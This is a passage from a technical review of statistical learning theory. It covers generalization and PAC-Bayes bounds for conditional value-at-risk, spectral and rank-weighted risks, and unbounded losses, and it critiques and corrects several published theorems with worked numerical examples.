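of the best possible, provided the first factor is at least α. With G = D = 1 and the usual example, this is 0.20. A version that passes over the data repeatedly needs smooth losses and enough passes, and its bound is at most about three times larger.

For convex problems, the gradient descent bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, d. The covering argument gives √(d/(nα)), so, ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient descent has the better guarantee once d exceeds 1/α. Its guarantee holds only on average over samples, so a particular training run can do worse.

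For nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, Soma and Yoshida prove less than their abstract suggests. Their theorem compares the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression at the learned threshold with the true CVaR of the same model. The difference shrinks like n^(−1/6), though the proof drops a factor of 1/√α. A small difference means that the algorithm has found nearly the right threshold for its model, but not that the model's CVaR is close to its training value or to the best achievable.

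### Softer limits on reweighting

The dual representation of CVaR caps every weight q at 1/α. Duchi and Namkoong study a related family in which individual weights can be larger, but the mean of q^k can't exceed c^k, where k is greater than 1 and c is a constant. As k grows, this constraint restricts large weights more tightly, and with c = 1/α the objective approaches CVaR. This family belongs to distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one.

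For bounded losses and classes with finite covers, they show that when k is at least 2, the model with the lowest sample risk comes within order c²/√n of the best in the class, up to logarithms. The rate is slower for smaller k. At k = 1.5 it is n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as much data rather than four times. The rate slows because a small k allows very large weights on very rare cases, and their contribution can't be estimated unless they appear in the sample.

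The theorems do not cover CVaR itself because they require a finite k and a sample of at least k cases. Even if they extended to CVaR, the factor c² would become 1/α², giving a worse bound than the others.

| Result | Conditions | What it limits | Dependence on α and n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curi and colleagues | M models | Gap between true and empirical CVaR | √(ln M)/(α√n), or √(ln M/(nα)) for underestimation |
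| Mansouri | M models | The same gap, on average | √(ln M/(nα)) |
| Lee and colleagues, first theorem | Any class | The same gap, and distance from the best CVaR | (R + 1/√n)/α |
| Lee and colleagues, second theorem | Any class | Average loss after CVaR training | σ/α + R + 1/√n, with the last term too small at small nα |
| Soma and Yoshida | Convex losses | Expected distance from the best CVaR | 1/(α√n) |
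| Duchi and Namkoong | Finite covers, finite k | Distance from the best value of a related risk | c²/√n for k ≥ 2, slower for k < 2 |

All six results assume losses with a known upper limit. Heavy-tailed losses and risks that weight losses by rank need further arguments, which later sections cover.

### Very large networks

None of these bounds is useful for a large neural network trained in the usual way. The VC dimension of standard networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the margin drops below the largest possible loss only when nα is well above a billion, which at α = 0.01 requires more than 100 billion independent cases.

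Lee and colleagues argue that Rademacher complexity suits networks better because it depends on the data. That helps only if the complexity is small on real data. Large networks can fit randomly assigned labels, and R is B/2 for a class that can match any pattern of high and low losses. The first theorem's margin then exceeds B/α, which is 100 times the largest possible loss at α = 0.01. Lee and colleagues also suggest that, by the second theorem, CVaR training has little downside for modern networks, because a rich enough class contains a model with almost no loss. But making the class rich enough to bring A and σ down to zero also increases R.

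A network that fits its training data perfectly has zero loss on every training case, so its empirical CVaR is zero for every α. Minimizing CVaR then has the same solutions as minimizing the average loss, and the guarantee consists only of the margin.

Mansouri's 2026 result settles the order for finite lists of models, but a network's possible weights don't form a short list. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) describe the bounds of Curi and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues as hard to use in practice. They instead use PAC-Bayes bounds, whose margin doesn't have to cover everything the network could have learned.

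## What do PAC-Bayes bounds say about CVaR?

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to a probability distribution over models rather than to a single model. The developer fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces another, the posterior, which gives more weight to models with low losses. These names come from Bayesian statistics, but *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) warns against interpreting them in the Bayesian sense. The prior only has to be independent of the data used in the bound, and the posterior can depend on those data in any way.

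The margin grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior, which is the posterior average of ln(posterior probability / prior probability). If the prior is uniform over a million models and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, the same logarithm as in the union bound. If the posterior is uniform over 1,000 of the models, the KL divergence is 6.9.

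For a neural network, the prior and posterior are usually normal distributions over the weights, with the same variance σ² and centres θ₀ and θ. KL is then ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²). It depends on how far training moved the weights relative to the noise, not explicitly on the number of weights. More noise makes KL smaller, but the network then has to perform well with noisier weights.

For losses between 0 and 1, a classical bound due to McAllester and improved by Maurer holds for every posterior at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

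average true loss ≤ average sample loss + √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where both sides are averages over the posterior. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.030 for KL = 100 and 0.20 for KL = 5,000. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bounds of this type have the most to offer when a class is large but its good members lie close together, so that a concentrated posterior has a small KL.

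Much recent work still concerns the average loss. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* applies PAC-Bayes to the expected loss in reinforcement learning. *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026) derives tighter explicit bounds for the ordinary risk of classifiers.

### The theorem for CVaR

Mhammedi and colleagues proved the first PAC-Bayes bound for CVaR in 2020. It assumes i.i.d. data and losses between 0 and 1. (The paper also treats some unbounded losses, which a later section covers.) Let N be log₂(n/α), rounded up, and let

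K = KL + ln(N/δ),

ε = √( 2 ln(N/δ) / (nα) ) + ln(N/δ) / (3nα).

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the posterior average of the models' true CVaRs is at most

Ĉ + √( 27ĈK / (5nα) ) + 2εĈ + 27K / (5nα).

Here Ĉ is the empirical CVaR of the averaged loss, which the developer computes by averaging the loss on each case over all the models in the posterior and then taking the CVaR of the n results. The second term is usually the main part of the margin when Ĉ is large, and it shrinks as Ĉ does. The third term corrects for the weights in the dual representation. The last term remains even if Ĉ is zero, but it falls like 1/(nα) instead of 1/√(nα). N grows so slowly that it has little effect on the bound.

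The theorem is false as printed. Suppose the prior and the posterior both put half their weight on each of two models, so that KL = 0. Each model has a loss of 1 on a fraction α of cases and 0 on the rest, and the two never fail on the same case. Each model has a true CVaR of 1, so their average CVaR is 1. But the loss averaged over the two models is 0.5 on a fraction 2α of cases, so its CVaR is only 0.5. With enough data, the theorem's upper bound approaches 0.5, which is below the average CVaR of 1.

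The proof needs only a modest repair. Let M be the posterior average of each model's own empirical CVaR, and change K to KL + ln(3N/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

average true CVaR ≤ M + √( 27MK / (5nα) ) + 27K / (5nα).

In the example M is close to 1, as it should be.

### How the proof works

As in the same paper's inequality for a single fixed model, the first step is to write a model's true CVaR, C, as the mean of Y = qL, where q is the weighting that attains the maximum in the dual representation. Y is at most 1/α, and its mean square is at most C/α.

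The second step relates the sample average of Y to the model's empirical CVaR. The weights q may not average exactly 1 over the sample, so Mhammedi and colleagues enlarge the permitted set to include all weights between 0 and 1/α whose sample average is within ε of 1. A Bernstein-type inequality shows that q belongs to this relaxed set with high probability. The largest reweighted mean over the relaxed set equals

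minimum over η of { η + |η|ε + sample average of (L − η)₊ / α }.

For nonnegative losses, this is at most 1 + ε times the empirical CVaR. This inequality follows from setting η to the threshold that gives the empirical CVaR, because that threshold is never larger than the empirical CVaR.

Next comes a moment bound. For any fixed model and any number λ between 0 and α/2, the expected value over samples of

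exp( nλ( C − sample average of Y − 3λC/(5α) ) )

is at most 1. This is Bernstein's inequality in exponential form, and the last term in the exponent comes from the mean square of Y.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula extends the bound from fixed models to a posterior that depends on the data. For any function f of the model,

posterior average of f ≤ KL + ln( prior average of e^f ).

Take f to be the exponent in the moment bound. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the prior average of e^f also has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it is then at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by nλ gives, for all posteriors simultaneously,

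average of C − average of the sample means of Y ≤ (3λ/(5α)) × average of C + (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (nλ).

The mistake is in the step where the proof returns to empirical CVaR. This step applies one set of weights q to the averaged loss, although each model has its own q. It also requires the weights to lie in the relaxed set for every model at once, but the proof shows this only for one model at a time.

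The repair applies the moment bound directly to C minus the model's empirical CVaR. If the sample weights average 1 or less, this difference is at most the sample average of C − qL. If they average more than 1 and the empirical CVaR is below C, the difference is at most the sample average of q(C − L). Both C − qL and q(C − L) have mean zero, never exceed 1/α and have a variance of at most C/α, so each satisfies the same moment bound. Covering these two cases and the remaining one, where the empirical CVaR is at least C, raises the limit in the moment bound from 1 to 3, which is why the new K contains a 3. The repair also removes the term with ε.

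The last step is to choose λ. A large λ makes the first term on the right large, and a small λ does the same to the second. The best value depends on KL and on C, but the moment bound requires λ to be chosen before seeing the data. The proof therefore takes a union bound over a grid of values α/2, α/4, α/8, .... Some value on the grid is within a factor of two of the best one, unless the best one is above α/2, in which case λ = α/2 is good enough. This gives √(27CK/(5nα)), where C is now the average true CVaR, and a little algebra replaces C with M.

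### How large the margin is

With n = 60,000 and α = 0.1, the tail sample size is 6,000. If δ = 0.025, Ĉ = 0.1 and KL = 100, the four terms of the printed formula are 0.100, 0.098, 0.010 and 0.096, which add up to about 0.30. If KL is 5,000 instead, the total is 5.3, which is uninformative because losses can't exceed 1. The table gives the corrected limit at the same 95% confidence.

| KL | M = 0 | M = 0.01 | M = 0.1 |
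|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

For M = 0.1, the limit reaches 1 when KL is about 700. The classical bound for the average loss has a margin of only 0.20 even at KL = 5,000, partly because it divides KL by n instead of nα. A useful CVaR guarantee therefore requires keeping the posterior much closer to the prior.

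As in the single-model inequality, the margin shrinks with CVaR because the variance of Y is at most C/α. A simpler route, which Mhammedi and colleagues describe for comparison, loses this. It takes an existing inequality for a single model, such as Brown's, and applies McAllester's general technique for turning it into a PAC-Bayes bound. The result has the form

M + √( (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (nα) ),

up to a constant. With the constant from Brown's inequality for underestimation, the margin in the example with KL = 100 is about 0.30 for every value of M. The corrected bound has a margin of 0.19 at M = 0.1 and 0.096 at M = 0, and is tighter as long as M is below about 0.45. Mhammedi and colleagues claim a second advantage for their theorem, that Ĉ is never larger than M. That advantage disappears with the correction.

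The correction does make the bound easier to compute. Atbir and colleagues object that Ĉ is the CVaR of an average over the whole posterior, and that standard inequalities don't usefully limit the error in estimating it. M is a plain average over models, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. If we draw 1,000 models from the posterior, we can be 95% confident that the estimate of M is at most 0.039 too low.

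The bound limits the average of the models' CVaRs, which can be lower than the CVaR of a system that draws a new model for every case. For the average loss, the two quantities are equal. But if half the posterior's models never fail and the other half always do, the average CVaR is 0.5, while such a system fails on half of all cases and has a CVaR of 1 for any α up to one half. The bound is also weak for a developer who draws one model and deploys it. If the average CVaR is 0.29, the chance that the drawn model has a CVaR of 0.58 or more can be as high as 50%.

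### Subgroups and single models

Atbir and colleagues prove bounds for a single model drawn from the posterior, which they call disintegrated bounds. These hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw. They replace the KL divergence with D, the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density at the drawn model, or zero if that logarithm is negative.

Their bounds cover a wider family of risks. An f-divergence measures how unequal a set of weights q is by the mean of f(q), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. An f-entropic risk is the largest reweighted mean loss among weights whose f-divergence is at most β. The family includes CVaR, for which f is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it, and the risks that Duchi and Namkoong studied, for which f(q) = q^k − 1. Mhammedi and colleagues had suggested the family as the next case to try. Atbir and colleagues require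 both an f-divergence of at most β and weights of at most 1/α, and call the result a constrained f-entropic risk, which becomes CVaR as β grows.

The weights can apply to groups of cases, such as the classes in a classification problem, instead of to individual cases. The risk is then the largest weighted average of the groups' mean losses, where no group's weight can exceed 1/α times its reference weight. Suppose there are G groups, with n_g sample cases and reference weight p_g in group g. The drawn model's risk is at most its sample risk plus

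√( Σ p_g (D + ln(2G√n_g/δ)) / (2αn_g) ),

where the sum is over groups. If the reference weights are the groups' shares of the sample, p_g/n_g is 1/n for every group, and the margin is of order √(G(D + ln(Gn/δ))/(nα)). It depends on the tail sample size divided by the number of groups. Equal reference weights can make it much larger, because a small group then has a large p_g/n_g.

A guarantee for groups may not protect against rare failures within them. If a classifier fails on 1% of the cases in every class, its group risk is 0.01 for every α, but its CVaR over individual cases at α = 0.01 is 1.

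With one case per group, G equals n and the bound above is useless. For this regime Atbir and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality instead. In the version they use in most of their experiments, the margin is

(1/α) √( (2D + ln(4/δ)) / (2n) ).

They call this asymptotically tighter than the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues because it has no ln N term. The comparison is for growing n with α fixed, and the new bound depends worse on α, with a factor of 1/α where the older bound has 1/√α. As with a single fixed model, McDiarmid's inequality gives the margin from the expected value of empirical CVaR, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin from the true CVaR.

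### Training on the bound itself

A self-bounding algorithm minimizes a generalization bound during training and returns the model with its guarantee. Atbir and colleagues split the training data in half and use the first half to learn the centre of a normal prior. On the second half, the algorithm repeatedly draws a model from the current posterior, computes its risk on a batch of cases, adds the margin and adjusts the centre of the posterior to reduce the total. It then returns one model drawn from the final posterior.

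They tested this on 19 public datasets of 215 to 20,000 cases, using a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and also a linear model. The main results are for the four most imbalanced datasets, including one of 11,183 mammography cases in which the smaller class makes up 2%. They held out 20% of each dataset for testing, set δ = 0.05, tried six values of α from 0.01 to 0.9, and repeated each experiment three times.

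All the bounds became tighter as α grew. At α = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, the bound for classes was the smallest, though it limits an easier quantity than the other two. Training on it also gave the best F-score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, on all four of the most imbalanced datasets. Of the other 15 datasets, it was best on nine and the bound for individual cases was best on six. In 68 of 76 comparisons, the setting with the lowest bound did not give the best F-score.

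The formulas can guarantee little from the available data when α is small. The mammography experiment leaves about 4,470 cases for the bound, of which about 45 are expected to fall in the tail at α = 0.01. The margin for classes is then at least about 0.5, even if the posterior equals the prior. The margin for individual cases is above 2 on all 19 datasets.

The posterior must have stayed very close to the prior. It was trained for ten passes over the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001. The Adam optimizer usually moves each weight by about the learning rate or less at every step, which would make KL roughly 0.1 or less even on the largest dataset. Nearly all the learning therefore happened on the first half of the data. The bound worked much like a test on held-out cases, with a correction for choosing the prior from 60 candidates (one after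 each of 20 passes over the data, for each of three learning rates).

Atbir and colleagues also ran the experiments with a second risk, based on entropic value-at-risk, for which f(q) = q ln q and β = ln(1/α). This second risk is the same as CVaR, because with weights capped at 1/α, the mean of q ln q cannot exceed ln(1/α), so the extra constraint has no effect. The similar results therefore can't confirm that the bounds work for risks other than CVaR, although Atbir and colleagues take them as confirmation.

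## What is known for spectral and rank-weighted risks?

CVaR gives equal weight to every loss in the worst fraction α and ignores the rest. Some users prefer a gradual weighting, such as one that rises steadily towards the worst case. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), for example, offers a choice of weightings for limiting harm when developers fine-tune language models on human feedback.

An L-risk allows any weighting by rank. Let the rank t run from 0 for the smallest loss to 1 for the largest, and let Q(t) be the t-quantile, the loss at that rank. For a weight function w, the L-risk is

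∫ w(t) Q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

In a sample of n losses, the weight on the i-th smallest loss is the area under w between (i − 1)/n and i/n. A spectral risk is an L-risk whose weight function w is nonnegative, integrates to 1 and never decreases towards the worst losses. These conditions make the risk coherent.

Khim, Leqi and colleagues (2020), in *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning*, list the mean, CVaR, the trimmed mean and a risk based on prospect theory as examples. Prospect theory is a psychological account of how people weigh uncertain outcomes, and the corresponding weight function is U-shaped:

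w(t) = 1 + 3(1 − b)(3t² − 2(a + 1)t + a) / (a² − a + 1).

Its lowest value is b, at t = (a + 1)/3. The table shows these risks for the running example, in which 90% of cases have a loss of 0, 9% have a loss of 0.1, and 1% have a loss of 1. Total variation is the sum of all the rises and falls of w.

| Risk | Weight at rank t | Spectral? | Total variation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
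| Mean | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.019 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0 up to 0.95, then 20 | Yes | 20 | 0.28 |
| Expected larger of two losses | 2t | Yes | 2 | 0.037 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 1.11 from 0.05 to 0.95, otherwise 0 | No | 2.2 | 0.0056 |
| Prospect theory, a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | Falls from 2.4 to 0.4, then rises to 1.9 | No | 3.6 | 0.034 |

Khim and colleagues write the true L-risk as the mean of L × w(F(L)), where F(L) is the probability of a loss no larger than L. This formula matches the integral only if there are no ties. In the example, it gives every loss of 0.1 or more a weight of 20, so CVaR is 0.38 instead of 0.28. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026), which calibrates controllers on held-out data, uses the same formula and assumes a continuous loss.

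### Weights that depend on the whole sample

The standard inequalities for averages assume independent terms, but the terms of a sample L-risk are dependent because each loss's weight depends on its rank. One new large loss can change the weight of every smaller one. CVaR avoids this problem because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is an ordinary average once the threshold is fixed. A general weight function has no such single-threshold formula.

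Khim and colleagues split the error into two parts. The first comes from replacing each loss's rank in the sample with its true rank, F(L). If the sample ranks are wrong by at most ε, a jump in the weight function w affects only losses ranked within about ε of the jump. The average error in the weights is therefore at most of order ε times the total variation of w. Since ε is of order n^(−1/2), this part shrinks at the usual rate even for CVaR, whose weight function jumps by 1/α.

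The second part is the error in an average of independent terms, L × w(F(L)), which the proof must bound for all models at once. It uses a cover, as for an infinite class under CVaR, but this cover must also approximate the weights. Suppose the loss distributions of two models differ by ε. If w is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is limited, their weights differ by at most a multiple of ε. If w jumps by 1/α, their weights can differ by 1/α on a share ε of the cases. The mean difference is then only ε/α, but the proof measures distance by the root mean square, which is (√ε)/α. When ε is of order n^(−1/2), this distance is of order n^(−1/4).

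The margin is of order n^(−1/2) for Lipschitz weights and at best n^(−1/4) for weights of bounded variation. Halving the margin takes 16 times as much data at the slower rate, compared with four times as much at the faster one. Both results require i.i.d. data, losses between 0 and a known bound B, a loss that changes gradually with the model's prediction, and a finite VC dimension for the class of functions that indicate whether a model's loss exceeds a threshold.

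The loss distributions of the models must also have a suitable cover. Khim and colleagues verify this for logistic regression with inputs spread uniformly over a ball. They have to keep the weights away from zero, where every case has the same loss and the distribution function becomes a single step.

### Why the slow rate comes from the proof

The earlier bounds for CVaR already shrink like n^(−1/2), so CVaR's jump can't cause the slower rate. Khim and colleagues suggest that a finer argument might give a faster rate. In their experiments with logistic and linear regression, on samples of 20 to 22,100 cases, the largest error over a grid of models fell about as fast for CVaR at α = 0.1 as for the mean.

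A short argument gives the faster rate for every bounded weight function. Let g(u) be the total weight on the worst share u of cases. For CVaR, g(u) = min(1, u/α). For losses between 0 and B, the L-risk equals

∫ g(P(L > x)) dx, with x running from 0 to B.

The function g is the integral of w, so it has no jumps even where w does. If no weight is larger than W in absolute value, the slope of g is at most W. When every estimated exceedance probability is within ε of the truth, the L-risk is therefore within BWε of the truth. The VC condition of Khim and colleagues already makes ε of order n^(−1/2) for all models at once. (They weight the i-th loss by w(i/n) instead of the area under w, which changes the sample L-risk by at most B/n times the total variation.)

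### One bound for many risks

Leqi, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, bound the largest error in estimating any exceedance probability, over all models and thresholds. This one bound also limits the error for many Hölder risks, which change by at most a constant times some power of the distance between two loss distributions. For bounded losses and power 1, these include the variance and all L-risks with bounded weights. Because the bound covers these risks simultaneously, a developer can choose among them after looking at the data.

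For a list of M models, their limit on the error in the exceedance probabilities is

2√( ln(4M) / (2n) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With a million models, a million cases and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.0067. A union bound over the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives 0.0030. The proof of the first limit uses a complexity bound whose constant is too small. For one model and one case, the complexity is 1, but the bound gives 0.83. The limit still holds for a finite list because the union bound is smaller. For infinite classes, the error is of order √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension of the threshold questions.

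The drawback is that W = 1/α for CVaR, so the margin has the same factor of 1/α as in the one-data-point argument. At α = 0.01, the two limits give margins of 0.67 and 0.30, whereas Kagrecha and colleagues' inequality with a union bound gave a margin of 0.064 for underestimation.

Leqi and colleagues use the theory to compare five image classifiers, each about 69% accurate on 50,000 ImageNet images. The union bound implies that every estimated exceedance probability for the five models is within 0.0073 of its true value. But the comparison uses cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, so the theorem for risks doesn't apply unless the loss is capped. The figures labelled as CVaR for the worst 5% appear to be for the worst 95% instead. Each equals the model's mean loss divided by 0.95, up to rounding, which is what CVaR for the worst 95% would be if the easiest 5% of images had almost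 no loss.

### Spectral risks as mixtures of CVaRs

Spectral risks allow a tighter bound because each is a mixture of CVaRs. For example, the average of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.05 has a weight of 0.5 up to rank 0.95 and 10.5 above it. Any nondecreasing weight function w can be built from such steps. A jump of height h at rank 1 − α contributes CVaR at level α, with a share of hα in the mixture. Where w rises smoothly, the mixture has density αw′(1 − α) at level α. The plain mean, which is CVaR at α = 1, has a share of w(0).

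According to *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024), each spectral risk has exactly one such mixture, whereas a general coherent risk that depends only on the loss distribution is the worst case over a set of mixtures. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) shows that the usual sample estimate of a spectral risk is the same mixture of CVaR estimates. The error in a spectral risk is therefore the same mixture of the CVaR errors.

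For a list of M models, Mansouri's bound on the average size of the largest CVaR error is of order B√(ln(2M)/(nα)). Averaging over the mixture gives

B × A × √( ln(2M) / n ), where A is the mixture's average of 1/√α.

For infinite classes, the earlier margin for CVaR was 2B√(κ/(nα)) + 4Bκ/(nα), where κ is a complexity term that grows with the VC dimension. It holds for all α at once, because the inequality behind it concerns only exceedance probabilities. The error also can't exceed B, and the smaller of these two limits is never more than 3.24B√(κ/(nα)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model and every spectral risk therefore satisfies

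true risk ≤ sample risk + 3.24 × B × A × √(κ/n).

In terms of the weight function w, A is half the integral of w(1 − u)/√u over u from 0 to 1. The mixture's average of 1/α is the largest weight, W. Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, A is at most √W. Every spectral risk with bounded weights therefore has a finite A, and its margin depends on at most √W rather than W.

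Some unbounded weight functions also have a finite A. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) lists the proportional hazards risk, for which g(u) = u^β with β between 0 and 1. Its weights grow without limit towards the worst case unless β = 1. A equals β/(2β − 1) when β is above one half, and is infinite otherwise.

| Spectral risk | Largest weight, W | A | 1 / smallest α in the mixture |
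|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected largest of 100 losses | 100 | 8.9 | Infinite |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.05 | 10.5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Expected larger of two losses | 2 | 1.3 | Infinite |
| Proportional hazards, β = 0.75 | Infinite | 1.5 | Infinite |
| Proportional hazards, β = 0.5 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

When β is below one half, capping each CVaR error at B still gives a margin of order n^(−β), up to logarithms. An example shows that this slow rate is unavoidable. Suppose a model fails with probability 1/n, and its loss is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. Its true risk is n^(−β), but about 37% of samples of size n contain no failures and so give an empirical risk of 0. With β = 0.25 and n = 10,000, these samples underestimate the risk by 0.1.

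The last column of the table matters for a recent result in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026), which uses mixtures of CVaRs to bound the error for policies that allocate a treatment, such as a college place. The margin is of order n^(−1/2) for bounded outcomes and covers coherent risks that are the worst case over several mixtures. It is proportional to 1/α_min, where α_min is the smallest tail fraction in any of the mixtures. Burgh and Melo remark that α_min is positive for any spectral risk with bounded weights, but the weight function 2t is a counterexample. Its mixture has density 2α over tail fractions α that extend down to zero, so α_min is zero and their bound is infinite, although no case has a weight above 2. Using A avoids this problem. For a worst case over several mixtures, the relevant value is the largest A among them.

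Their empirical example also shows how loose such bounds can be. On data for 3,010 young men, choosing college subsidies by CVaR at α = 0.25 instead of by the mean raises the CVaR of log wages by 0.17. The theorem's 95% bound on the chosen policy's shortfall from the best one is at least 7 on the same scale, even with the complexity term set to zero. The theorem also assumes that the effect of college on wages is known, whereas they estimate it in the example.

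*Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) proves that estimated portfolios converge to the best one, again with the mixture restricted to levels away from the extremes.

### Weights that favour small losses

Rank weights can also exclude the largest losses. Maurer, Paudice and colleagues (2020) do this for clustering and related tasks in *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization* (an L-statistic is a sample L-risk), assuming that the largest losses come from contaminated data. In one experiment, they mix 2,000 pictures of sneakers and trousers with 2,000 pictures of other clothes. Minimizing the mean of the smaller half of the losses recovers clear images of a sneaker and a pair of trousers, while ordinary clustering blends in the other clothes.

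They prove three uniform bounds for bounded losses. One bounds the mean of the smallest fraction ζ of losses, with a margin of order 1/(ζ√n) plus a complexity term divided by ζ. The rate is still n^(−1/2) even though the weight function is discontinuous. The proof follows Lee and colleagues' argument for CVaR, which applies because the mean of the smallest losses is B minus the CVaR of B − L.

The other two bounds require Lipschitz weights but allow larger weights on larger losses. The first has a margin of order n^(−1/2) that depends on Gaussian complexity, a version of Rademacher complexity that uses normal random variables instead of random signs. The second depends on the variance of the sample L-risk. When that variance is close to zero, the part of the margin that depends on the complexity of the class shrinks at a rate close to 1/n, but a term of order n^(−1/2) that doesn't depend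 on the complexity remains.

### Losses without an upper limit

For a single fixed model, the usual sample estimate works without a known upper limit. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, assume that the mean of |L|^p is finite for some p greater than 2 and that no weight exceeds W. The root-mean-square error of the sample spectral risk is then at most

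2W × p/(p − 2) × (E|L|^p)^(1/p) / √n.

The weight function may be discontinuous, so the result covers CVaR, with W = 1/α. At α = 0.01, n = 100,000 and p = 4, the limit on the typical error is about 1.3 times the fourth root of E[L⁴]. By Chebyshev's inequality, a limit about 4.5 times as large holds with 95% probability. Earlier work obtained exponentially small failure probabilities under stronger conditions. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) assumes bounded weights and losses with exponentially thin tails, and *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (2019) treats normal and exponential losses.

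None of these results covers training. Mehta and colleagues point out that ranks also make training difficult, because stochastic gradient descent uses only a small batch at a time. A batch with a single example has nothing to rank, so the algorithm minimizes the average loss whatever the weight function. They propose a method that tracks ranks across the whole training set. Another option is to put the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula inside the mixture, as *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (2024) does, but this needs a separate threshold for every α.

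*Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses* (Holland and Haress, 2021) gives a guarantee for a trained model. The guarantee requires the loss to be convex in the parameters and have finite variance, the loss distribution to have no ties, and the weights to be Lipschitz, which excludes CVaR. At each step, the paper's algorithm shifts the parameters by a distance γ in a random direction and measures the loss there on a fresh case. It weights this loss by its estimated rank among M other fresh cases, then moves the parameters against the random direction in proportion to the weighted loss.

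With n cases in total, Holland and Haress set M to about √n, which leaves about √n steps. The shift adds an error of order γ, and the noise adds one of order n^(−1/4)/γ. With the best γ, which balances the two, the expected gap from the lowest achievable risk is of order n^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as much data. Tuning M, which they suggest as a way to improve the rate, can improve only the constant, because M and the number of steps enter the bound in the same way and their product can't exceed n.

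They extend the result to high probability by running the algorithm several times and picking the best model on fresh data. Their theorem seems to use too few runs. At δ = 0.001 it uses three, and if each run can fail with probability up to 1/e, as the theorem's constant suggests, all three can fail with probability 5%.

The n^(−1/8) rate comes from an algorithm that relies only on loss values and uses most of its data to estimate ranks. Holland and Haress note that methods using gradients achieve n^(−1/2) for CVaR. For spectral risks in general, *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) proves, without assuming bounded losses, that gradients computed from sorted samples converge to their true values.

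## What changes when losses are unbounded or heavy-tailed?

Most of the CVaR bounds so far assume a known upper limit B on the loss. Squared error, cross-entropy and many financial losses have no such limit. Without it, a guarantee needs an assumption about how quickly large losses become rare.

A loss with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E[exp(s(L − μ))] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2)

for every number s. The probability of a loss more than t above the mean is then at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)), as for a normal distribution. A sub-exponential loss satisfies the inequality only for s between −1/b and 1/b, so its tail can fall as slowly as exp(−t/(2b)). The exponential and Poisson distributions are examples. For a heavy-tailed loss, the left-hand side is infinite for every positive s. If P(L > t) = t^(−2.5) for t above 1, for instance, losses above 100 are only about 300 times rarer than losses above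 10.

### Light tails and a conjecture about α

*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gave the first CVaR bounds for unbounded losses that are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential. The bounds limit only overestimation, the less dangerous error, and their constants depend on the unknown density of the loss near VaR. The sub-Gaussian bound also requires the parameter σ to be so small that the probability of exceeding VaR would be below α. For a continuous loss that probability is exactly α, so no continuous loss meets the condition as printed.

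In *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, Bhat and Prashanth bound the error of the empirical CVaR in both directions. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the area between two distribution functions, and CVaR changes by at most 1/α times that area. A bound on the distance between the true and empirical distributions therefore also bounds the CVaR error. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the density near VaR, but its constants are not explicit.

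Mhammedi and colleagues give explicit constants for underestimation. Write x for ln(1/δ)/(nα). With one constant corrected, their result for a sub-Gaussian loss is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

CVaR − empirical CVaR ≤ (σ/α) √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + |T − μ| ( √(2x) + x/3 ),

where T is the nα-th largest observed loss. (The paper prints √(x/2) instead of √(2x). Bernstein's inequality, on which this term rests, gives √(2x), because the variance of the weights can be close to 1/α.) With n = 100,000, α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the first term is 0.94σ. For a normal loss, the second is about 0.20σ.

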